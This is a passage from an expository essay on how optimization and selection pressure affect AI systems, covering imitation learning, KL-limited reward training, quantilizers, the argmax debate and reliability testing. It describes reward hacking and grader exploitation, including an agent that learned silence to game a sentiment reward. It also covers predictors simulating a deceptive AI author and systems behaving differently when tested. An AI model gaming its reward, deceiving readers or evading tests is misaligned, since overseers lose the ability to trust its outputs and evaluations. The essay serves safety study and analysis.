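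Even the rest of the text may be affected, because people may pick up the models' habits. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026) reports that in about 740,000 hours of podcasts and 360,000 academic talks, words ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve" and "meticulous", abruptly became more common after its release. One analysis estimated how often people would have used the words without ChatGPT and attributes the increase to the model. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) found a moderate increase in the use of such words in unscripted speech and suggests, more cautiously, that models may be amplifying changes already under way. If people are adopting these words from models, a developer who removed every machine-written page would still be training on some text that models had influenced.

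## Whether models trained to imitate or predict avoid the problem

Most of the systems described so far choose whatever scores highest. An imitator instead learns to act as a person would in the same situation, and a predictor learns how likely each possible continuation of a text or recording is. A language model's first phase of training produces a base model, which predicts ordinary text. Training doesn't reward imitators or predictors for extreme outputs, so the argument might not apply to them.

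Suppose people answer a certain question with "yes" 90 percent of the time and "no" 10 percent of the time. Developers usually train predictors to minimize logarithmic loss, which is −ln q when the model gives probability q to the answer that occurs. The average loss is lowest when the model gives "no" a probability of exactly 10 percent. Raising that probability to 50 percent increases the average loss by 0.37 nats per answer, and lowering it to 1 percent increases it by 0.14. If the model were instead trained to maximize reward, and "no" earned even slightly more than "yes", the best policy would be to say "no" every time.

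Marklund and colleagues prove their theorems only for objectives that score outcomes. They contrast these with deontological objectives, which score actions directly, as when developers train a system to copy what people did. An imitator running the energy grid in their example would score worse for loosening the safety thresholds if the engineers it learned from did not loosen them, no matter how few outages followed.

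*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) adds that a purely predictive model is myopic, meaning that it makes each output the best prediction at that point and does not choose early outputs to make later ones easier to predict. It would therefore not rearrange the world to make it more predictable, unless it was predicting an agent that would. This does not show that training produces such a model, although ordinary training did behave this way in Krueger and colleagues' prediction test.

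*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda, also gives a formal guarantee for an imitator that can ask the person it imitates for help. If an action has the same effect whoever takes it, an event that would be extremely unlikely if the person were acting is also unlikely when the imitator acts. This is reassuring because, as Cohen and his coauthors point out, people keep most truly devastating events below a 1 percent chance.

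The argument that imitation avoids the problem is strongest when the model stays in situations its teacher knew, people accept its typical outputs, and developers don't train it further, but often none of these conditions holds.

### Errors that lead to unfamiliar states

An imitator's small mistakes can take it to places its teacher never went. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that this can make errors grow with the square of a task's length. Suppose an imitator makes a mistake in a fraction ε of the states its teacher visits, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Over T steps, its total cost can exceed the teacher's by up to

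T²ε.

With a 1 percent error rate over 100 steps, the bound equals the maximum possible loss of 100, so it rules out nothing.

Total error can grow with the square of a task's length because a longer task has both more chances for a mistake and more steps left after one. Suppose a self-driving car has a 1 percent chance of leaving the road at each step and can't find its way back. On average, it spends about half a step off the road in a 10-step trip, but about 37 steps in a 100-step trip. The car reaches unfamiliar places by accident rather than by searching for them, so those places need not have extreme scores.

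Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation) in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*.

1. The teacher performs the task, and developers train an imitator on the record.
2. The imitator performs the task, and the teacher gives the right action for each state the imitator reached.
3. Developers add these answers to the record, train a new imitator on all of it, and return to step 2.

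DAgger was tested on a racing game in which a kart can fall off the track. When the imitator learned only from a person's laps, more laps did not reduce its falls, because the laps were all very similar and it did not learn from them how to recover from mistakes. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of training. In a Super Mario game, the teacher was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from a distance, so an imitator that learned only from its play often got stuck right in front of them.

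Drift did less damage in a handwriting task, where the model used its prediction for the previous letter to help read the next one. Accuracy was 83.6 percent with ordinary training and 85.5 percent with DAgger. A mistake on one letter affected only a small part of the next input, since the image of the next letter was always correct.

DAgger's guarantee depends on how easily the teacher could repair a mistake. If a wrong action adds a penalty of at most u when the teacher takes over straight afterwards, the total extra penalty over T steps is roughly uTε, where ε is now the error rate in states the imitators themselves reach. With u = 2, an error rate of 1 percent over 100 steps adds about 2 instead of up to 100. But someone has to label all those states, which can be expensive or impractical.

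According to *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024), the penalty for length can also vanish without this extra labeling. Behavior cloning is imitation from a fixed record of the teacher's runs. In the paper's simplest case, the teacher always takes the same action in a given state. Until the imitator's first wrong action, its run looks exactly like one of the teacher's. Its chance of going wrong at some point when acting alone therefore equals its chance of disagreeing with the teacher somewhere in the teacher's own runs, and the record provides evidence about that chance. A run that goes wrong loses at most R, the largest possible total payoff.

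If the teacher's policy is one of N candidates and the imitator minimizes logarithmic loss on n recorded runs, its average loss is at most

8R ln(2N/δ) / n

with probability 1 − δ. The length of the run doesn't appear. With a million candidates and 95 percent confidence, 14,000 recorded runs limit the loss to 1 percent of R, whether a run has 100 steps or 10,000.

This is compatible with the quadratic bound, which takes the error rate per step as given. An imitator with a 1 percent chance of error at each step errs at least once in 63 percent of 100-step runs. With thousands of recorded runs, training would almost certainly select the teacher's policy over that one.

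The result requires that one rule governs the whole run and that the imitator can represent the teacher's policy. The kart's simple linear controller may not have met the second condition, which could explain why it needed DAgger. Foster and colleagues also find that the penalty can return when the teacher's actions vary, as people's do. If payoffs accumulate at every step, the number of recorded runs needed can then grow with the square of a run's length, and no imitation method avoids this in the worst case. The penalty is smaller when the variation in the teacher's choices has little effect on the final result.

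In experiments on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the imitator's loss did not grow with the length of the task. The results for text generation were similar but less clear-cut. These findings concern average performance in the environment where the teacher acted. Limiting the average loss to 1 percent of R still allows one run in a hundred to lose all of R.

Drift can also build up from one model to the next when people adopt a model's habits and later models train on their writing. *Why simulator AIs want to be active inference AIs* points out that this can act as selection even without reward, because later training favors whatever people chose to repeat.

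### Asking for rare outputs

Users rarely want an average piece of text. Hubinger and colleagues describe prompting as conditioning, which means that the model predicts what would follow if the prompt had appeared in its data. A user who wants an excellent answer can therefore write an opening that mostly excellent answers would follow. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an output after conditioning is

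its base probability × (chance of the condition given that output ÷ overall chance of the condition).

Conditioning a model on a property multiplies each output's probability by the chance that the output has the property, divided by the chance that a random output from the model has it. The first chance can't exceed 1, so if one output in a thousand has the property, no output becomes more than 1,000 times as likely. Best-of-1,000 has the same limit. Conditioning on an output being in the top 0.1 percent gives exactly the distribution of a quantilizer with q at 0.1 percent. This is slightly more selective than best-of-1,000, whose pick falls outside the top 0.1 percent about 37 percent of the time. A base model with no preference for extreme outputs therefore produces them when a user asks for them.

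Conditioning also changes which source of the text is most likely. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an exceptionally strong chess game. In 1990 the players would almost certainly have been human, but by 2022 a strong enough game almost certainly came from a computer. Suppose computers play 1 percent of recorded games, and one in ten computer games reaches a certain standard, compared with one in 100,000 human games. Computers then account for 99 percent of the games at that standard.

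A major worry about models trained to predict text is that someone will request a text people are unlikely to produce, such as a full solution to the alignment problem. The most probable explanation for such a text may be that a deceptive AI wrote it to manipulate its readers. The model would then predict what that AI would write, and the result could be harmful even if the model were no more capable than a person. This could happen without any examples of such an AI in the training data, as long as the model assigned some probability to such an AI having written the text.

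The limit on density ratios implies that if the base probability of a deceptive author is one in a million, conditioning on one-in-a-thousand quality can raise it to at most one in a thousand. The probability can exceed one half only if the condition itself has a probability below two in a million. Hubinger and colleagues also mention that the model might instead attribute the text to a world where alignment research is further along, which would limit how strange its predictions become.

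A prompt can only describe what a document looks like, so it uses appearance as a proxy for quality. When Hubinger and colleagues gave a version of GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that no single solution existed. When they added the label of a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, it wrote that the report presented a full solution. The label changed the model's claim, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the model was making its best attempt.

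In another of their tests, a GPT-3.5 model wrote an article about the future of AI and ended it by saying that an AI had written it. They took this as a sign that the model was already predicting AI authors, but noted that its later training might have biased it toward calling itself an AI.

"Conditioning Predictive Models" (2023) recommends conditioning on people doing the work without AI. If a model instead predicts a future full of dangerous AIs, its predictions would be dangerous too, so careless conditioning helps only if things were going well anyway. The paper still described careful conditioning as the safest way then known to get human-level or slightly better work from language models.

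### Simulators and predictors

Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting all the text on the internet is harder than being a human, so the task doesn't limit a model to the abilities of the people who wrote the text. For example, a scientist who writes up an experiment has seen the results, but a model predicting the write-up has to work them out. Yudkowsky also concludes that it would be surprising if models solved the task by thinking as humans do.

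The pseudonymous writer janus prefers the word "simulator". A definition quoted in a comment on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* describes a simulator as a model trained to predict its data, which can generate new sequences that follow the learned probabilities. On this view, the model can write the words of a character who pursues goals without pursuing those goals itself. The prompt determines which character appears, and a simulated planner may search for extreme options even though the model was trained only to predict.

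Yudkowsky's argument is convincing as a claim about the training task, which can require more than human ability. It doesn't show how a trained model works inside, because a model can do well on a task without solving all of it. On both views, typical outputs are a poor guide to what a model can produce when a user asks for something exceptional.

### Training a predictor for reward

A model trained only to imitate can't easily discover what nobody knows how to do. Marklund and colleagues give the example of curing cancer, which a designer can reward but not demonstrate. Developers therefore usually train a base model further for reward, with a KL penalty.

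Some people think the model is still a simulator after reward training. *Astral Codex Ten's Janus Simulators* reports the view that ChatGPT is still a language model simulating a character, the "Helpful, Harmless, and Honest Assistant". If so, reward training mostly changes which character the model simulates. Hubinger and colleagues likewise treat training with a KL penalty as a kind of conditioning. This would be reassuring if the base model gave moderate probability only to things people might really do.

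Cohen and colleagues, who prefer KL limits to the alternatives, found a problem with this reasoning. Suppose people never take a certain action, but a base model that learned from them gives it a probability of 0.5 percent because the data can't rule it out. The base model is still an excellent imitator, and the KL divergence of people's behavior from it is only 0.005 nats. A policy identical to the base model has zero KL divergence from it but infinite KL divergence from the people, because it sometimes takes an action they never take. Limiting a policy's KL divergence from an imitator therefore doesn't necessarily limit its divergence from the people being imitated.

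Their main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that considers every possible program for predicting people's actions and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. The argument has four steps.

1. Pick an event that has never happened but is simple to describe.
2. For every program in the mixture, there is a second program that behaves identically until the event happens and then pursues the reward as well as possible.
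3. The second program is longer by some number of bits, Δ. Since the event has never happened, the data fit both programs equally well, and the second keeps at least 2^−Δ of the first one's weight.
4. After the event, the imitator must therefore give at least a 2^−Δ share of its predictions to reward-seeking. A policy that switches to reward-seeking with certainty diverges from the imitator by at most Δ bits.

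Δ is the combined length of the descriptions of the event, the reward and a target score, plus a constant for the code that searches for good plans. It doesn't depend on how long the agent runs after the event. If Δ were 30 bits, or about 21 nats, an agent with a budget of 21 nats could follow human habits until the event and then pursue the reward for as long as it runs.

More data about people barely helps, because it covers only events that have already happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows over time, but more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

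Real base models don't weigh all possible programs, and the theorem applies only if the KL allowance exceeds Δ. Cohen and colleagues call this constant small, but even a 100-character program is 800 bits long, or about 555 nats. A total budget of 20 nats would be too small to cover that, but a limit of 0.1 nats per token would add up to 555 nats after 5,550 tokens.

In one experiment, an agent played a teacher in a conversation with a student. The base model Mixtral generated the student's replies, and the agent's policy had to stay close to Mixtral, within a total KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats. Another model scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Conversations ended at 256 tokens.

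With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. It used much of the budget in the first few turns to establish a pattern in which both sides were silent, and continuing the pattern then took very little more. An empty student reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and because empty turns were short, more of them fitted into the conversation. With 10 nats, the agent used nearly all its budget on the same pattern but managed it only some of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo, acting as judge, preferred the base model's conversations to those of the 10-nat agent 85 percent of the time and to those of the 20-nat agent 89 percent of the time.

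If a policy always produces a pattern while staying within 10 nats of the base model, the base model must give that pattern at least a one in 22,000 chance. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps replying with silence in even one of 22,000 real conversations, so they guess that the agent had moved further from human conversation than from the base model. When conversations were longer but the total budget was the same, empty replies were about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20, although the average divergence per token was smaller.

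These results support the claim that a predictor gives too much probability to simple patterns and that reward training can exploit this. Hubinger and colleagues saw something similar without reward training: the base model davinci tended to repeat itself and recite memorized text when they set it to always take the most probable next token. But the silent teacher did not wait for an unprecedented event, and the simplicity of silence does not come from its high reward. The silent-teacher experiment therefore tests the parts of the argument about simple behavior but not the theorem's sudden switch. Cohen and colleagues say that both the base model and the training were too weak for that.

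The proposed remedy is a more cautious imitator, from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. It keeps every model of the teacher that remains plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three plausible models give an action 5, 2 and 0 percent, the imitator gives it 0. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the imitator uses the remaining probability to ask the teacher for help. As long as the true teacher is among the plausible models, the imitator never makes an action more likely than the teacher would. A policy that stays within a KL budget of this imitator therefore stays within the same budget of the teacher.

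The requests for help become rarer over time, since the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite. However, nobody knows how to compute this imitator for a real language model. Developers could approximate it with several separately trained models, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe could occur, because all the models might miss the same possibility. They also expect the remedy to reduce performance, because a limit strict enough to prevent radically inhuman behavior could also rule out some ways a system might surpass people.

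## Whether real AI optimizers search hard enough for the argument to apply

The strongest versions of the argument describe an agent that examines every possible plan and carries out the one with the highest score, a procedure researchers call argmax. Nobody can build such an agent for realistic tasks, since 50 steps with ten options each already allow 10^50 plans. Real systems compare far fewer options, and their developers often limit the optimization on purpose. The mathematics of selection still applies to them, but the strength of the effect depends on how hard they search.

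### The case against the argmax picture

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that argmax is a poor picture of intelligence and a bad design to aim for. In the system he considers, an actor proposes plans and a grader scores them. If the actor optimizes only for the score, it will look for plans that the grader overrates. Turner was about 95 percent confident that nobody would train a grader able to withstand an actor of comparable intelligence. He expects the same problem with goals as simple as petting dogs or planting flowers, so he attributes it to the design rather than to the difficulty of describing what people want.

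His alternative is a system that cares about the thing itself. Suppose a mother could make her son care either about working hard or about whatever she would judge to be hard work. At first, he would study in either case. But a very clever son who cared only about her judgment would start looking for flaws in it, such as an argument that makes her give him an absurdly high rating. A son who cared about hard work would have no reason to look for them.

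Turner adds that people think of a few plans and pick one that seems good, rather than planning by argmax. If errors in judging plans are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, someone who picks the best-looking of three equally good plans overrates it by about 0.85 on average, compared with about 4.9 for the best-looking of a million. An agent that knows its judgment is fallible also has a reason to avoid lines of thought that are likely to mislead it, whereas an argmax agent has to score every misleading plan correctly.

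Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, argued in 2023 that training processes are not adversaries, because the mathematics that governs them doesn't react to what designers do. Computer security experts, by contrast, assume an opponent who is thinking about how to defeat them. Pope accepts that a misaligned AI would be an adversary once it existed, but he thinks the main question is how often training produces a system that games its instructions. He considers pretraining on large amounts of text a major advance, and cites experiments in which a language model with enough pretraining stopped relying on superficial shortcuts in a small set of examples and learned the intended rule.

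*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) compares how strongly several training methods reward a system for exploiting the helper models that train or check it. It rates this incentive low for imitation and high for reinforcement learning on a learned reward model. The ratings are subjective, but they support Turner's claim that the incentive to exploit a grader depends on the design. However, reinforcement learning on a learned reward model is also one of the most common ways of training language models.

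### Replies to the critics

Garrabrant's argument in *Optimization Amplifies* applies to any optimization, with or without an adversary, so Pope's point doesn't refute it. But the size of the effect depends on the amount of optimization. For example, choosing the better of two options can at most double the probability of any outcome.

Arbital's page on edge instantiation argues that making an agent search less may not prevent harmful plans, because a single maximizing stage anywhere in the process can be enough to select one. Suppose an agent accepts any plan for filling a cauldron that has at least a 99.9 percent chance of success. If 1,000 plans qualify and one of them floods the building, an agent that picks at random floods it one time in 1,000. But if an earlier stage of the agent's thinking ranks the plans by how little memory they use, and the flooding plan uses the least, the agent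 floods the building every time, even though its final choice involves no maximizing.

Another reply is that limited systems may be safe only because they can't do much. A commenter on *Do the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be* would largely trust Gato, a model trained to predict actions, but doubted that it could surpass people. The commenter also could not think of a reinforcement learning design that could become a strong general AI and would not search for flaws in its own value function.

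Turner's preferred agent can also fool itself. One critic suggested that the son who values hard work might read about brain surgery and ask a friend to operate on him to make him more diligent. Turner agreed that such an agent could make this mistake, and claimed only that it would not seek out such mistakes. He also described how one desire can lead a person to misjudge what serves another, as when someone who wants a golden laptop persuades himself that buying it would help the economy.

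Both sides therefore agree that argmax over a flawed score would be dangerous, but they disagree about whether capable systems will work that way internally. Even if none do, training still selects for a score, and developers can measure how strong that selection is.

### How far training can search

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 mathematics problems. At each step, the model wrote eight answers to each of 128 problems, and training made the correct answers more likely. After 450 steps, it had attempted each problem about 230 times. If a solution had a constant one-in-1,000 chance of appearing in each attempt, the model would have found it at least once on only about a fifth of the problems.

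The search is much wider for a trick that works on every problem. The model wrote about 460,000 answers, so a trick with a one-in-100,000 chance per answer would have appeared four or five times. This kind of training is therefore more likely to find a flaw in the scoring program than an unusual solution to one particular problem.

Several features of training limit how far the policy moves. Gradient descent starts from a pretrained model and changes it gradually. A common method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), also stops rewarding an update once it has changed a token's probability by more than a set fraction, often 20 percent. But PPO measures that change from the policy just before the update, so the limit resets each time. If every update raised a token's probability by 20 percent, a one-in-a-million token would approach certainty after 76 updates.

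A KL penalty measures the distance from the starting model, but developers can leave it out. Yue and colleagues did, as earlier projects had, to avoid constraining what the model could learn.

Even a small divergence can add up over a long output. Suppose a trained model diverges from its base model by 0.01 nats per token. That is enough to raise the probability of an option from 50 percent to about 57 percent, which would look almost normal to someone who examined a single choice. Over 1,000 tokens, the divergence totals 10 nats, which is enough in principle to make a one-in-a-million event more likely than not. If every token were an independent choice of this kind, the trained model would pick the favored option about 571 times on average, compared with 500 for the base model. The base model would pick it at least 571 times in only about four runs in a million, while the trained model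 would do so in about half of its runs.

A limit on the whole run avoids this but can be very restrictive. If an agent writes a million tokens and its developers allow 10 nats in total, it has 0.00001 nats per token. If the agent spread that evenly, it could move a 50 percent choice to only about 50.2 percent. It can still improve a lot if a few tokens matter most, but small improvements throughout the run are almost impossible.

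Another option is to limit changes in the states a system reaches. Suppose a warehouse robot has a 0.01 percent chance each minute of leaving through a fire door, and can't get back in. Over an eight-hour shift, it spends about 2 percent of its time outside on average. If training raises the chance to 0.1 percent a minute, its actions diverge from what they were before by only about 0.0014 nats per minute, but it spends about 20 percent of its time outside.

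Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan proposed in 2025 that developers penalize changes in how often a system visits each state and takes each action there. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward over the cases the base policy visits. If each gain is measured in standard deviations, they showed that

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r.

Here χ² is the average density ratio under the new policy, minus 1. With r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a proxy gain of 1 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5. If χ² were 100, even a proxy gain of 5 would not guarantee any true gain. The correlation of 0.8 came from familiar cases, so it is weak evidence about a policy that mostly reaches other states. A developer using this method has to estimate how often each policy reaches each state, which is usually harder than comparing action probabilities.

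### What reinforcement learning adds to a base model

If training only made a model's existing good answers more frequent, testers could preview much of its effect by sampling the base model many times. Yue and colleagues tested this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct. The table shows the results of their 450-step run.

| Training steps | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 |
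|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 9.9% | 67.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 26.1% | 66.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 33.6% | 65.3% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 42.5% | 64.3% |

Training nearly tripled the model's chance of solving a new problem on its first try, but slightly reduced the share of problems it could solve within 256 tries. The researchers found the same pattern in programming and in problems with images. With enough attempts at a set of competition problems, the base model could solve 23, including all 19 that the trained model could solve. Most of the base model's successes on the hardest problems contained valid reasoning, so lucky guesses don't explain the result.

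Yue and colleagues suggest that the cause is starting from a pretrained model. There are far too many possible texts for a model to explore them from scratch, the way AlphaGo Zero explored Go. Pretraining makes sensible answers likely enough to earn rewards, but answers far from what the base model would write usually fail, and training discourages them.

Two other studies support this conclusion. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a model solved only after training. When sampled 64 times on each problem, the untrained model solved all 29 at least once. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) tested a sampling method that favors passages to which the base model assigns high probability. Without further training, this method nearly matched reinforcement learning on familiar kinds of reasoning task. These results suggest that much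 of the benefit of training comes from concentrating on answers near the center of the base distribution rather than searching its tail.

Other experiments show that this limit depends on how developers train. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain that the hardest problems contribute nothing to ordinary training because it compares answers to the same problem. If every answer fails, none is better than the average and there is nothing to reinforce. Ordinary training lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 points across their five models. They then ran three rounds of training, each preceded by worked solutions to about 20 problems near the limit of the model's ability, which raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models. As with the few hacked solutions in *Countdown-Code*, a small number of examples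 greatly changed what reinforcement learning could reach.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, got further without worked solutions. They invented a programming language based on Manufactoria, a game about sorting robots, so that no model could have seen it before. A 4-billion-parameter model solved none of 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each, and training that rewarded only complete solutions stalled. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case passed, and switched back to rewarding only complete solutions once the model had made some progress. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1 percent of the model's programs were fully correct, and then the success rate suddenly rose to nearly 100 percent.

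By the same reasoning as for the balls in barrel A, 12,800 failures suggest an average success rate below about one in 4,000. Training therefore made success thousands of times more likely, which requires a divergence of more than 8 nats. Someone who sampled the base model 128 times per puzzle would not have predicted this success, and the success rate gave little warning for hundreds of steps. The partial credit mattered, though, because it led the model toward the solution. A harmful trick that earned partial credit might become more common in the same way, but Sun and colleagues did not test this.

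These results cover fairly small models and short training runs, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether much longer training would eventually surpass the base model. In the study of the 29 problems, 2,000 more training steps raised accuracy from 30 to 41 percent. On present evidence, ordinary reinforcement learning easily strengthens behavior that a base model shows once in a hundred attempts, and it can reach much rarer behavior when something rewards the intermediate steps.

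### Systematic and erratic failures

Selection produces predictable harm only if the pressure has a consistent direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by pursuing the wrong goal consistently or by behaving erratically. They divided a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter. Suppose the right answer is 10. If a model's answers average 12 with a standard deviation of 1, the squared bias is 4 and the variance is 1, so variance accounts for 20 percent of the error. If they average 10.5 with a standard deviation of 3, variance accounts for 97 percent. The researchers call this share error-incoherence.

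Hägele and colleagues measured how much of AI models' error came from scatter, meaning inconsistency across repeated answers to the same question. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models on tasks that included science questions, programming and questions about AI safety, usually collecting at least 30 answers per question. Scatter made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned longer or took more actions. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, although that trend was noisy. The researchers expect future failures to resemble industrial accidents more often than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

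Critics dispute how much follows from this. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (RobertM, 2026) objects that the technical meaning of "incoherence" differs from the ordinary one, and that the experiments don't justify conclusions about future AI. *Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* notes that the main experiment groups questions by how many tokens the models spent on them, which leaves room for other explanations. Harder questions, for example, take longer. Hägele and colleagues did compare long and short answers to the same question, and the long ones were more scattered but about equally accurate. However, the models determined the length, so confusion may have caused the long answers. When the researchers instead gave models a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure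 also combines failures with different causes and remedies.

A model can be optimizing even when its share of scatter is high. A model that tried to cheat every time, but failed in a different way each time, would count as highly incoherent. Scatter also increases the effect of outside selection. If the scores of a model's answers have a standard deviation of 1, the best of 100 answers scores about 2.5 above the average. With a standard deviation of 3, it scores about 7.5 above. A user or training process that always keeps the highest-scoring answer can therefore turn an erratic model's flukes into its regular output.

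### Choosing to optimize less

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer is a deliberately weak optimizer that picks at random from the top-scoring fraction q of a base distribution. No option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so the average harm can't exceed 1/q times the base distribution's average, for any measure of harm that is never negative. The main attraction is that this limit holds even for kinds of harm nobody has thought of. The designer needs to know only that the base distribution does little harm on average. No other method can guarantee the same limit for every possible kind of harm and achieve a higher average score.

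Suppose that a warehouse manager's ordinary plans cause an average of $20 a day in damage that the score leaves out, and that the scores follow a normal distribution.

| Fraction q | Average score, in standard deviations above the base | Highest possible average damage per day |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 | $200 |
| 1% | 2.7 | $2,000 |
| 0.1% | 3.4 | $20,000 |

Making the selection 100 times stricter less than doubles the gain in score, while the upper limit on damage rises a hundredfold. This is a good argument for stopping early, but neither it nor Marklund and colleagues' "Goldilocks' Law" shows where to stop.

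The guarantee depends on the base distribution, and Turner asks where a designer would get one that contains enough good plans. Random actions are useless for most tasks, and a model trained to imitate people may give inhuman actions more probability than people do. If one plan in 1,000 is disastrous and the disastrous plans score highest, a quantilizer with q at 0.1 percent will always choose one. The limit also applies only to the unit being chosen, so if a system selects one action at a time, the limit for a whole run multiplies with every step. Choosing among whole runs avoids this, but picking from the top 1 percent requires generating about 100 runs for each one used.

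Developers can avoid that expense by training. In Yue and colleagues' experiment, a developer who drew 256 answers from the untrained model and could recognize a correct one would solve 69 percent of the new problems. A single answer from the trained model solved 28 percent, but at a tiny fraction of the cost per problem. Training is a large one-time expense and each later use costs little, so a company with many users has a strong reason to prefer it.

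Competition adds to this pressure. Some people argue that an AI that holds back will lose to one that doesn't if both start with the same resources. Turner thinks this is backwards, because an argmax agent wastes effort defending its score against its own search. He is probably right about argmax, but no competitor can run it. Real competitors choose between moderate amounts of optimization, such as q at 1 percent or 0.1 percent, and choosing 0.1 percent adds about 0.7 standard deviations to the score in the warehouse example. Where the highest score wins everything, as in an auction, that difference could decide the result. The company that searches harder gains the extra score, while other people may bear the damage.

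## What success on ordinary cases predicts

If a system passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, its failure rate on further cases like the tests is below about 0.1 percent, with 95 percent confidence. The reasoning is the same as for the balls in barrel A. The table uses the limits on selection worked out earlier to show how much of this claim still holds if selection occurs between testing and use.

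| What happens in use | Highest failure rate that the 3,000 tests allow |
|---|---|
| Same cases as in the tests | 0.1% |
| Best of 10 candidates | 1% |
| Best of 100 candidates | about 10% |
| Best of 1,000 candidates | 63% |
| Shift of 0.1 nats | 3.7% |
| Shift of 1 nat | 22% |
| Shift of 10 nats | 100% |

The last row gives no protection because 6.9 nats are already enough to make a one-in-1,000 event certain.

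The 0.1 percent ceiling assumes that the tests are independent, that the graders notice every failure, and that the system doesn't change or behave differently when it recognizes a test. If the 3,000 tests are 300 questions in ten wordings each, the ceiling could be as high as 1 percent. If the graders miss half of the failures, the ceiling doubles. The best-of-n rows hold for any score, but they assume that the candidates come from the distribution the tests sampled and that selection happens only once. Choosing the best of 100 at two successive steps would leave no ceiling. The rows in nats assume only that somebody has measured the divergence over whole outputs.

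These are only upper bounds. The actual failure rate depends on whether failures tend to score higher than other cases, and a record with no failures can't show that.

It is usually better to test the answers that selection picks. If 3,000 tests on the best of 100 answers all come back clean, they restore the 0.1 percent ceiling, as long as users apply the same score to the same number of candidates. This takes 300,000 answers but only 3,000 judgments, whereas testing single answers would take 300,000 judgments to support the same claim. For a shift of 10 nats, even a 10 percent ceiling would take more than 10^45 clean tests of the unshifted system, so the only practical option is to test the shifted system.

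### Operational profiles

Software engineers faced a version of this problem long before language models. Musa's *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (1993) defined an operational profile as a quantitative description of how people will use a system, and recommended that developers divide their effort accordingly. Suppose a cash machine never fails at withdrawals but fails once in 100 PIN changes. If 5 percent of customers change a PIN and the rest withdraw cash, the machine fails 0.05 percent of the time. If 40 percent change a PIN, it fails 0.4 percent of the time.

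Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argued that a program's reliability depends on the environment in which it runs. The same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and they knew of no way to calculate a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

*Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) later offered a partial answer. It adjusts a worst-case limit on the failure rate according to how much more often each segment of the code runs under the new profile. For some programs, this gives a limit that holds under any profile. The method resembles a limit on the density ratio, with segments of code in place of outcomes. It would be hard to apply to a neural network, which runs much the same code whatever the input.

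Small errors in the profile may also matter more than expected. *A Case Study to Investigate Sensitivity of Reliability Estimates* simulated programs and found that errors in the reliability estimate grew nonlinearly with errors in the profile.

Even a perfect profile leaves the problem of numbers. Littlewood and Strigini asked what an observer who starts with no opinion about a program should believe after it has run for some time without failing. Under their model, the chance that it will also survive a further period t is

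t₀ / (t₀ + t),

where t₀ is the failure-free time so far. After 3,000 clean tests, the next 100 will all succeed with a probability of about 97 percent, but the next 3,000 will do so only half the time. An observer can be more confident than this only by starting out more confident, and needs a good reason for that. In one of their examples, someone who tests for 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that the program will probably run for a million must essentially have believed it beforehand.

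Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test an aircraft control program. If the program's chance of failing on a ten-hour flight can be only one in a billion, its average time to failure must be about 10 billion hours. Testing one copy would take over a million years on average to produce a single failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years. Fixing bugs during testing doesn't shorten this enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs from one program to reach the target, and that finding the last would take about 340,000 years. The exception is a system that acts rarely and is quick to test. A program that handles one input a month, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each input, could pass such a test in 16 days.

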